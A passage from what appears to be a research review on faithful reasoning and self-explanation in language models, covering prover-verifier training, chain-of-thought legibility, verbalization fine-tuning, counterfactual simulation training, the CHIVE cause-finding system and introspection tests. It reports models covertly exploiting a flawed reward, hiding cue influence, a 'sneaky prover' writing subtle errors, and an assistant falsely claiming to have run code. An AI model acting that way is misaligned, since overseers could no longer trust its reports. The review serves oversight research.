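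reward = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the prover's role

reward = −V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not

reward = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

A helpful prover gets a reward of −1 for a correct but unconvincing solution, but only −0.3 for a wrong solution with V′ = 0.3. Kirchner and colleagues prioritized convincingness because prioritizing the role made training less stable. This choice may have contributed to the method's loss of accuracy.

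People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them as accurately as solutions from the original model, which had learned from human-written solutions. The prover also solved many more problems than the original model, but it improved only half as much as a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

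Training against a small model also helped people, which is encouraging, although the experiment covered only school maths. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and when the two had equal compute, the prover's solutions were hard to read. The method also produces a model that is good at writing subtle errors. In a pilot study that the researchers say may be flawed, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over successive rounds.

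Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by splitting the job between two models. They trained a solver only to be correct, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver's accuracy was 57.0%, and its solutions were 56.9% accurate after translation. A single model that they trained using Kirchner and colleagues' method reached 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

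Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the solver's final answer. This is a much weaker requirement than stating what produced the answer, because the translator could replace the solver's whole method with a simpler one and the translation would still count as faithful. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that legibility lets a reader verify a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it".

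### Reasoning that becomes vague or hard to read

Developers still train most reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what this does to a small model's reasoning on 40 kinds of puzzle. They tested whether the reasoning mattered by cutting it off at each token, making the model answer immediately, and measuring how far the probability of its final answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. They tested whether the reasoning was complete by removing the answer from it and checking whether another model would give the same answer from what remained, with and without seeing the question.

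After training, the model's written reasoning mattered less on 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle and was less complete on 17. The model seems not to have needed the reasoning on many of them. A copy trained to answer immediately did about as well on the puzzles where the reasoning had ended up scoring low on both measures. On such puzzles, the original model's reasoning often shrank to a vague plan.

Training on written explanations fixed much of this. For eight of the worst kinds of puzzle, Yu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student. They trained the small model to imitate 64 of these solutions before the usual reinforcement learning. The score for whether reasoning mattered ended at around 0.4 instead of 0.05, and the score for completeness at around 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also rose. Adding either score to the reward also made the reasoning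 more useful and left accuracy about the same.

Imitation helped here because the model wrote the explanation before its answer. It learned a method as well as a way of talking, and its answers came to depend on the steps it wrote. Changing the model's method to fit the explanation is another way to make the explanation faithful. This works only if the model uses the steps, so researchers still have to test whether it does.

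Other models write reasoning that people struggle to read. According to *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, DeepSeek-R1 and two other models often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. It is unclear whether newer models have improved. The forum discussion *The unintelligibility is ours* cites excerpts in which GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still use odd words such as "marinade" and "illusions", as OpenAI's earlier o3 did, but these are only a few published snippets.

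Developers measure legibility in different ways, which makes their models hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that they all report a 0 to 4 score, assigned by a language model whose grades researchers have calibrated against human ratings. Emmons and colleagues use such a scale and separately grade whether the reasoning contains everything the model needed for its answer.

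Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested instead whether weaker models could use the reasoning. They gave two small models increasingly long opening sections of a stronger model's reasoning and counted how often the small models reached the right answer. Across 12 stronger models, the more accurate ones tended to be slightly less helpful (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh in helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first and DeepSeek-R1 third, and both were among the four most accurate, so high accuracy doesn't have to make a model's reasoning less useful to weaker models.

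DeepSeek-R1's result also shows that what helps a weaker model may not suit a human reader. Small models could use its reasoning even though it was long, repetitive and sometimes full of nonsense. Because prover-verifier training uses small models as stand-ins for people, this is a reason to check its results with people each time.

Some researchers are moving reasoning out of text to save time. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* describes a model that reasons in lists of numbers and can turn them into readable steps on request. It uses about 70% fewer tokens than written reasoning. Its training has separate rewards for accurate answers and readable steps. But a readable step could be plausible without describing what the numbers contributed to the answer. To check, one would have to change the numbers and see whether the steps and the answer change together.

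### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof justifies a result, so it can be useful even when it doesn't show how anyone found that result. If people simplify a proof that a model wrote, the new version may show more clearly why the theorem is true. But each simplification can also make the proof a less faithful account of how the model found the result.

A machine-checked proof separates the two even more sharply. If Lean accepts a proof, a reader can rely on the theorem without trusting the model or following the argument. The reader still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, since Lean would also accept a correct proof of a different one. Lean's check doesn't show which steps contain the main idea or whether the method would work on other problems. The Unique Games proof passed this check even though a specialist needed help to read the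 accompanying paper.

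## Training on how answers change when the input changes

Some claims in a model's explanation of its behaviour are easy to test, although no program can check a whole explanation the way Lean can check a proof, whatever its source. If a model writes that it chose A because a professor recommended A, a researcher can delete the professor from the question and run the model again. The result easily labels the claim as true or false, without anyone having to decide whether it sounds right.

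A label based on how a model's answers change when the input changes depends on the particular model, unlike an explanation written by a person. Two models that give the same answer for different reasons get different labels, so training can reward each for reporting its own reason.

### One word at a time

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried a very simple version of this. They used two models based on Meta's Llama 2 and tasks such as deciding whether a tweet is positive or negative. To find the word that mattered most, they blanked out each word in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

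influence of a word = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without the word)

Suppose a model gives "I hate waking up early" a 0.9 probability of being negative, and the probability drops to 0.4 without "hate". The influence of "hate" is the difference, 0.5. If no other word has more influence, "hate" becomes the correct explanation in the training data.

The models learned to explain their answers in one of three styles: naming the word the answer depended on, copying the sentence with that word blanked out, or changing a word so that their own answer would flip, as in "I love waking up early". An explanation passed if making the edit it indicated flipped the model's answer. Training raised the pass rate in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. For the larger model on tweets, the rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming a word and from 30.3% to 59.5% for changing one.

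The explanations in the training data passed only 30.4% of the time, so a pass rate of 25.5% is less poor than it sounds. Many answers don't depend on any single word. "I hate my awful job" would still be negative without "hate", so a correct explanation can fail this test.

Some of the improvement carried over between styles. A model trained only to name words in tweets also got better at blanking them out and at flipping its own answers. Transfer to other tasks was weaker. Learning to name words in tweets raised the pass rate for that style by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news headlines, but the other two styles mostly did not transfer.

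The model may have learned which words it relies on, or it may have learned only which words usually matter, since "hate" and "love" are good guesses for almost any tweet. On headlines it named different words, such as "Iraq" and "Google", but an outsider could have guessed those too.

### Teaching a model to admit that it followed a cue

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to written reasoning with a method they call verbalization fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B exam questions with cues that pointed to wrong answers. When a cue changed the model's answer but its reasoning did not mention this influence, they took the model's reasoning from the same question without the cue. Claude Sonnet 4 made small edits to this reasoning, adding that the cue had influenced the answer and changing the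 final answer to the one the cue suggested. They then trained Llama to imitate the edited versions.

This training was not meant to stop the model from following cues. Developers can't foresee every flaw in the rewards they use, so Turpin and colleagues wanted a model that would exploit a flaw openly. They tested this by adding reinforcement learning with a deliberately bad reward, which favoured wrong answers whenever a cue pointed to them. They measured

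undetected rate = (1 − admission rate) × share of answers that the cue determined

For comparison, they put two other models through the same reinforcement learning, one with no earlier training and one that had learned to ignore cues. The results below are for cues that did not appear in the earlier training.

| Earlier training | Admission rate before reinforcement learning | Admission rate after | Undetected rate after |
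|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Admit cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |
| Ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model trained to ignore cues looked safest, with an undetected rate of 2.5% compared with 6% for the model trained to admit using them. After reinforcement learning with the bad reward, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time, and the model trained to ignore cues almost never admitted that it was following them.

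The 94% admission rate doesn't show that the model avoids false claims of influence, because by then the cue determined nearly every answer. Reinforcement learning also did not penalise admissions. Punishing a model whenever it admitted to exploiting a flaw would reward it for keeping quiet, and this experiment doesn't show whether the model would still admit it under that training.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

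Hase and Potts also edit a model's reasoning, but they use a simulator to decide which reasoning needs editing . Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, has five steps:

1. Create pairs of questions. In the version with cues, the original question contains a cue and the changed question does not. In the general version, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking which item is the least of something instead of the most.
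2. Run the model on both questions. It reasons about the original question once in the version with cues and 16 times in the general version.
3. Score the reasoning. It counts as faithful if the simulator, after reading it, correctly predicts the answer to the changed question.
4. Rewrite reasoning that fails. An untrained copy of the model makes up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly.
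5. Train the model to produce the faithful reasoning and avoid the unfaithful reasoning.

Let x be the original question, r⁺ and y⁺ a faithful piece of reasoning and its answer, and r⁻ and y⁻ an unfaithful piece and its answer. The loss is

loss = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

The first term is the usual next-token loss on the faithful text. The second grows as the model gives the unfaithful text more probability. R is a weight, which Hase and Potts set to 5 when the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction. They set λ to 0.4, so avoiding bad reasoning counts for less than imitating good reasoning. With natural logarithms, the second term is about 2.3λR when the unfaithful text has probability 0.9, but only about 0.1λR when it has probability 0.1. The tiny number ε keeps the logarithm finite. After creating the questions, they repeat the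 rest of the process for up to six rounds.

One exam question asked how much stronger the Sun's pull on Mars would be if the Sun were twice as massive. A planted comment marked "four times as much" as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b simply stated that this was the correct answer. After training, it worked out that the pull would only double and remarked that the comment "seems wrong physically", but gave the comment's answer anyway. A reader could now tell that the wrong answer came from the comment.

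The method worked well with cues, raising the G-mean by about 35 points on exam questions and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. On one of these sets, which used the sentence pairs for which Camburu and colleagues had collected explanations, recall rose from 12% to 87% while the false-alarm rate stayed below 3%. Telling a large Qwen model exactly how the test worked, without training it, raised its G-mean by only 11 points, while training raised it by 36. The skill also carried over to new subjects. A smaller model trained on general exam questions improved from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical ones.

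On general questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and some of that gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better explanations. On two of the four sets, a simulator given only the model's answers also improved.

Another experiment suggests why the general version is harder. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the changed one, so the model had to describe how it would respond to a cue it had not seen. It could only guess the cue, so it might discuss a planted comment when the changed question instead mentioned a professor. The general version has the same problem, because a related question can differ from the original in many ways and no explanation of reasonable length can cover them all.

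Rewriting the reasoning reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. Rewriting also scored higher on new cues, at 81% against about 67%, and kept the reasoning about the same length, whereas reinforcement learning made it over a third longer. But rewriting is easiest when the missing statement is obvious. It succeeded almost every time with cues and at most 70% to 80% of the time with general questions.

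The method largely failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. Even when the training included such cues, the G-mean on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer. Hase and Potts suspect that the model handles negation badly. Every question had just two options, so a note that B is wrong supports A as clearly as a note that A is right. A model that had learned to detect what changed its answer should therefore have handled both kinds of cue. The model may instead have learned to recognise a certain kind of recommendation and to admit following it.

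Hase and Potts also compared their method with verbalization fine-tuning on exam questions. Their method raised the G-mean by 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. The comparison somewhat favours their method because it trains for something close to the G-mean, while verbalization fine-tuning is meant mainly to increase admissions.

In both methods, training may change how a model decides as well as what it reports. Before training, gpt-oss-120b may never have worked out that the Sun's pull would double. After training, it wrote down the right answer and then rejected it. The new reasoning could be a faithful account of a new process, which is good enough for an overseer, but it doesn't show that the model could have reported the old process.

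Reinforcement learning can also optimize a faithfulness score directly. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted random words or users' opinions into questions. They based the reward on how well mentions of the insertions in the models' explanations matched the insertions' effects on the answers. The correlation between mentions and effects rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. Training on random words slightly improved one of the two models' scores on opinions, but training on opinions did not improve either model's score on random words.

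### Finding causes that nobody planted

In real use, people want to know why a model did something strange when nobody planted a cue. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system, CHIVE, to find the causes of such behavior.

CHIVE runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and collects up to 30 responses to each. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. After 5 to 15 such experiments it writes an explanation, and a judge model checks whether the experiments support it. Each investigation costs about one to two dollars.

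In one case, a user had asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that the result would be between 2 and 9 or made a similar mistake. When CHIVE renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this kind of mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

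Further edits narrowed down the cause. Gemma made the mistake 57% of the time with the names "upper" and "lower", and about 10% of the time with "multiplier" and "offset". Removing the rest of the program made little difference. With a comment explaining what the two numbers did, the error rate was still 73%. Gemma seems to have relied on what the names suggested, even though it had usually worked through each step of the calculation correctly.

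CHIVE also finds false explanations in written reasoning. In one example, a prompt asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, explaining in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, but when CHIVE moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly overlooked the effect of position when they explained their choice of stockings.

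### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into training data. They showed a model its own response and asked whether an edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and no if it had changed it by at most 15. They left out cases in between. The correct answers came from rerunning the model, so they did not depend on whether Opus understood the behaviour.

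They trained two models, each on more than 36,000 such questions. Opus had investigated the smaller one, Qwen3-8B. The other, Qwen3.5-397B, had investigated itself, so its improvement could not have come from imitating a stronger model.

Both models got better at predicting the effects of edits in new investigations, including ones based on a very different source of conversations. They also improved on planted cues, which the training had not targeted. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier training of this kind had carried over only between similar tests, such as from one wording of a cue to another.

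In one of the cue tests, the model was asked whether its verdict on a personal dispute would change if the user had not given an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. Qwen3.5-397B answered no every time before training, and afterwards answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. Its answer probabilities distinguished the two kinds of case better than its answers did.

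On new investigations, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations. So they had learned a lot about their own behaviour, but not clearly more than a strong outside reader could work out. Karvonen and colleagues also found that a different model with the same training predicted the effects just as well.

A model's predictions of how its answers would change are of little use in themselves, because anyone who can edit the prompt can rerun the model. The skill would be useful if it carried over to questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Nobody can check directly whether the skill carries over to those questions, so transfer between tests that researchers can check is important.

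*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses similar labels to detect misbehaviour. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate role, the observer, which answers questions about the model's behaviour in its normal role, the assistant. The observer first learned to predict the assistant's responses and to identify traits in them that came from hidden instructions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for accurate predictions about the assistant, including estimates of how often a behaviour would occur after an edit. Estimates closer to the measured rate earned higher rewards.

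On new tests of problems such as flattery, lying and cheating on programming tasks, the observer's scores ranked a bad response above an acceptable one about 91% of the time on average. Asking the assistant directly gave the correct ranking 78% of the time. In one conversation, the assistant claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user asked, but the observer correctly reported that the assistant had not run it.

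The observer scored highest when it answered without reasoning first. Reinforcement learning raised its score with reasoning from 72% to 82%, still below its score without reasoning, although part of the gap comes from a different scoring method. The results are therefore good evidence for training a separate observer, but weaker evidence that learning to reason about edits made it perform well.

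Training a model can also make its labels out of date, because they describe the model as it was before. Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalising Qwen3-8B for drifting from its original behaviour on ordinary conversations. Its behaviour barely changed, but its predictions did not improve. Developers could therefore add this sort of training at the end without much effect on how the model treats users.

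### Explanations in the model's own words

A yes-or-no question already contains a possible cause, so an open explanation could be much more useful because it might name one that nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained both models to answer "why did you do that?" with the report from the investigation, which listed the likely causes, the experiments that supported them and the ideas that had failed.

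This training worked much less well. The tests with planted cues measured how accurately a model reported whether the cue had affected its answer. Accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.68 for Qwen3.5-397B, slightly above the 0.64 that Opus achieved as an outside reader. Qwen3-8B did not improve.

Qwen3-8B's results show why the admission rate is a poor target. When a user's opinion had changed the model's answer, the model said so 1% of the time before training and 84% of the time afterwards. But the trained model also said the opinion had changed its answer in 82% of cases where the opinion had made no difference. It had learned to report being influenced, with almost no ability to tell when it had been.

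For behaviour without planted cues, Karvonen and colleagues gave each explanation to five simulators that could also read the conversation. Explanations the models gave before training did not help. Those they gave after training helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models' explanations were specific and confidently worded but often wrong. Weak simulators still predicted better with them than by guessing on their own. Strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation, and they sometimes abandoned a correct prediction after reading the explanation.

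Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Mayne and colleagues got better results with ordinary explanations because the tasks differed. A prediction of heart disease from a patient's record has only a few possible reasons, whereas Gemma's mistake about a random number could have had almost any cause.

The training data may also have contributed. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they did not use them as correct answers in any evaluation. A model that imitates these explanations learns their confident style and mistakes along with whatever is true in them, a problem that the label for a single edit doesn't have.

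### Reporting a whole set of preferences

Some reports cover far more than one edit. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. For example, Macbeth chose between condos that differed in five respects, including size and ceiling height. Each respect had a random weight from −100 to 100, and the character chose the option with the higher total:

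total = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Each a is the option's value on one attribute, measured on a common scale, and each w is the weight the character gives that attribute. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height, −40 for size, and zero for the other three attributes. A condo rated 0.9 on both ceiling height and size scores 72 − 36 = 36. One rated 0.7 for ceiling height and 0.1 for size scores 56 − 4 = 52, so Macbeth chooses the smaller condo.

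The training data contained 50 choices per character but not the weights. The models learned to choose in line with the weights, and the researchers estimated the weights each model was using from its new choices. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each factor. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The correlations were 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, so common sense does not explain the result.

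Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest they knew of for people reporting their own weights (about 0.80). A correlation of 0.75 still means the reports account for only a little over half of the variation in the weights (0.75² ≈ 0.56).

The training also improved reports about characters' preferences that nobody had trained into the models, such as what Jean Valjean would look for in a cereal. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Improvement on untrained preferences is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for random weights, because an outsider could also guess these preferences.

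An accurate set of weights predicts the model's choice between any two condos, so it is much closer to a complete explanation than a report that one cue affected an answer. Such an explanation was possible because the researchers designed the task so that five numbers would describe the decision. Plunkett and colleagues leave open how the models produced accurate weights. The models may have drawn on information about their own decisions, or learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's preferences.

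### What a rerun can certify

A label from a rerun shows how much one edit to one input changed the model's behaviour. It can confirm or refute one claimed influence, but it does not show that an explanation is complete.

In the random-number example, renaming either "max" or "min" alone removed most of Gemma's mistakes. The explanations "the name 'max' misled me" and "the name 'min' misled me" would therefore both pass the test, but each would leave out that the names had their full effect only together.

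The opposite can happen when there are two sufficient reasons. Suppose a professor and a planted answer key both recommend A, and either would be enough to persuade the model. Removing either one alone wouldn't change the answer, so both would be labeled "no influence", and a model trained on those labels would learn to deny the influence of two sufficient reasons for its answer.

Researchers could find such cases by removing several phrases at once, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional phrase. A prompt with 20 phrases that might matter has 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. With 30 responses for each, one prompt would need more than 30 million runs.

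CHIVE also labels a change of up to 15 percentage points as no effect, which is reasonable when the rates come from 10 or 30 responses. But if mentioning an applicant's religion changed 10% of a bank's loan decisions, a model trained on such labels could learn to report that religion made no difference.

Rerunning a model on a changed input shows what its answer depends on, but not how it works the answer out. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it said it had carried the 1, but it had used a different method. Editing the question can't reveal this as long as Claude adds correctly, because both methods give the same sum.

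## Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

A model that could observe its own workings might be able to report things that developers can't learn by editing its input. But it might instead guess at its workings from its behaviour, as an outsider would, in which case developers could just as well ask a different model.

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it has information about that fact that another model trained on the same data lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to how people know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour.

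A model's correct report about itself is not enough to show privileged access. A setting called the temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. In one experiment, a model correctly identified its own temperature after writing a sentence. In later tests, its report depended on the style of the sentence. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as well.

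### Two models trained on the same data

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced what is now the standard test. Researchers train models A and B on the same examples of A's behaviour, then ask both to predict what A will do in new cases. If A predicts its own behaviour better than B does, it may be drawing on something that was not in the examples.

The questions were about small details of A's responses. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked for the second character of its response. The model had to answer immediately, without writing the response first. The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 examples from six kinds of task and tested it on six other kinds.

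Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, was correct 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the results can't be due to one model being better at the task. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama hardly improved after the first 10,000 examples.

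Binder and colleagues then changed how GPT-4o behaved by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. This training included no further questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself during the earlier training, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

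Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, by working out internally what they would write and then reporting the second character of that text. This would explain why the models could not predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story. It would also make the result weaker evidence of self-knowledge. If you ask people which of two paintings they would choose, they can look at the paintings and choose one. They will predict their choice better than a friend could, but they may have no idea why they prefer that painting.

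*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes a related objection, that a model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two learned from different data or tend to learn different things. Models without special training also did badly on a test described in *Agentic Large Language Models*. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgements matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

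Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user's opinion had influenced their answer, and whether they would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" The models predicted themselves no better than another model could on either task. On the "Are you sure?" questions, Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These negative results are more relevant to explanations because the questions are much closer to "why did you say that?" than a question about the second character of a word is.

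### Describing activations and predicting the effects of changes

In November 2025, Li and colleagues extended the test from a model's outputs to its internal workings. They trained models to describe features and to predict the effects of swapping an activation and of deleting part of the input.

For the first task, they used features of Llama-3.1-8B that another automated method had already described. They inserted the numbers for a feature into the explaining model's input as if they were a token, asked what the feature meant, and trained the model to give the existing description. A judge model then scored the explaining model's descriptions of features left out of the training data.

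They also tested the trained models on full activations, which had no existing descriptions. For these, the score measured how well a simulator given the description could predict which words in a text would produce similar activations. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

| Model giving the description | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
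| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

A projection converts one model's activations into a form another model can take as input. Li and colleagues usually started it with random numbers and trained it along with the rest of the explaining model. For the aligned version, they first trained it to turn the small model's activations into the 70B model's activations for the same text.

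Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than Qwen3-8B did, and the gap was much larger for full activations. It also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower.

The second task used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers. The researchers replaced an activation with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of", and the explaining model had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would be. In the third task, an exam question came with a cue such as "Hint: The answer is B". The model had to predict whether deleting the cue would change the answer and what the answer would then be. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

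| Task | Model in question | Predicting itself | Other model predicting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping an activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Swapping an activation | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Deleting the cue | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Deleting the cue | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Each model did better on itself in both tasks. Training was essential. Without it, Qwen got only 5.0% right on the first task and 8.9% on the second.

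But the advantage doesn't seem to come mainly from reading activations. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen on the swapping task without showing it the new activation, it still scored 59.9%, higher than Llama's score with the activation. Qwen may have done better because it could predict how it would respond to such prompts. The third task is even easier to do this way, because a model can determine how it would answer without the cue by ignoring the cue and answering the question.

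### Whether similar models explain each other as well

Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of Llama-3.1-8B with the same design and similar training, explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as that model explained itself, on both new features and full activations. This suggests that Llama-3.1-8B did not rely on knowledge only it could have to describe its features well.

Li and colleagues found that models generally gave better descriptions when their activations were more like those of the model they were describing. On one measure, the similarity to Llama-3.1-8B was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the Instruct version, 21% for the 70B model with an aligned projection, and 0.1% for Qwen. Aligning the projection raised the 70B model's score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, so its main difficulty was apparently the unfamiliar form of the activations.

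Qwen's low score on full activations fits this account. Qwen scored 21.1, while a simple method that found the most similar feature in the training data and copied its description scored 38.9. Qwen had learned to describe features like those in its training data, but this skill did not generalize well to other activations. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.3 without training, so it could already interpret activations in its own format to some extent.

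A related model can explain a model's features better than the model itself can. When the researchers repeated the first task with Gemma-2-9B's features, Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5, its instruction-trained version scored 57.1, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. The instruction-trained version's general skill at following requests seems to have mattered more than having exactly the same activations as the model being explained.

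According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, methods that train one model to explain another's activations usually work better when the explaining model starts as a copy of the target. The review takes this as a sign that the target already encodes much of what it needs to interpret itself. But if a closely related model can explain the activations equally well, the advantage probably comes from familiarity with similar activations rather than from a model's knowledge of its own reasons.

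### The same pair of models with no advantage

Karvonen and colleagues ran the two-model test on data from CHIVE, their prompt-editing system. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether an edit would change Qwen's behaviour, and trained both to predict the same for Llama's. In each case, both models trained on the same 23,944 examples. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

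This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' third task, which used the same pair of models and also asked about the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also failed to find it for cues. Alternatively, a model might have to learn how the target behaves in general before it can learn to use any information of its own. Models learn that general behavior quickly when every example involves the same kind of cue, but the CHIVE examples are so varied that both models may still have been learning it.

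Whether the model could see the original response may also matter. Karvonen and colleagues' models could read it before predicting whether an edit would change it, as could the models in Binder and colleagues' two negative tests. In the tests where a model did better on itself, it had to predict an answer it could not see. An outsider is at a much greater disadvantage when the answer is hidden, because the model itself can work out what it would say. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since a model that has seen its answer to a question with a cue could still work out what it would have said without the cue.

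Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations had a small advantage over explanations from other model families, even though both models had given the same answer. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write reasoning before they answer, so it did not depend on a model rereading its hidden reasoning. But the researchers did not train the other models on the behaviour of the model being explained, and doing so might have closed the gap.

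### Explanations that follow a changing model

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (June 2026) reported in *Introspective Coupling* that when training changes a model's behaviour, its explanations can change to match, even though the labels still describe the old behaviour. They call this introspective coupling.

They trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions such as "If the cue were removed, how would your answer change?" The labels came from running the original model with and without the cue. Let q be such a question, e the correct explanation for the original model, x an ordinary input and y the model's answer to it. The loss, averaged over the training data, is

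loss = −log p(e | q) + λ × KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first term is the usual next-token loss on the explanation. The second, a behavioural regulariser, penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. KL measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities, p, have moved from the original model's, p₀. If the original model gave A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, the penalty is zero when the trained model does the same, and about 0.19 (with natural logarithms) when it gives each 0.5. The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments.

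The regulariser reduced the drift but did not stop it. For example, if the original model answered A with a cue and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times, the old explanation, "my answer would change to B", is now false. The researchers checked which explanation the model gave in new test cases where the old and new behaviour called for different ones. Of the explanations that matched one or the other, 79% fitted the model's current behaviour for cues in exam questions, 82% for verdicts on people's conduct in Reddit posts, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role.

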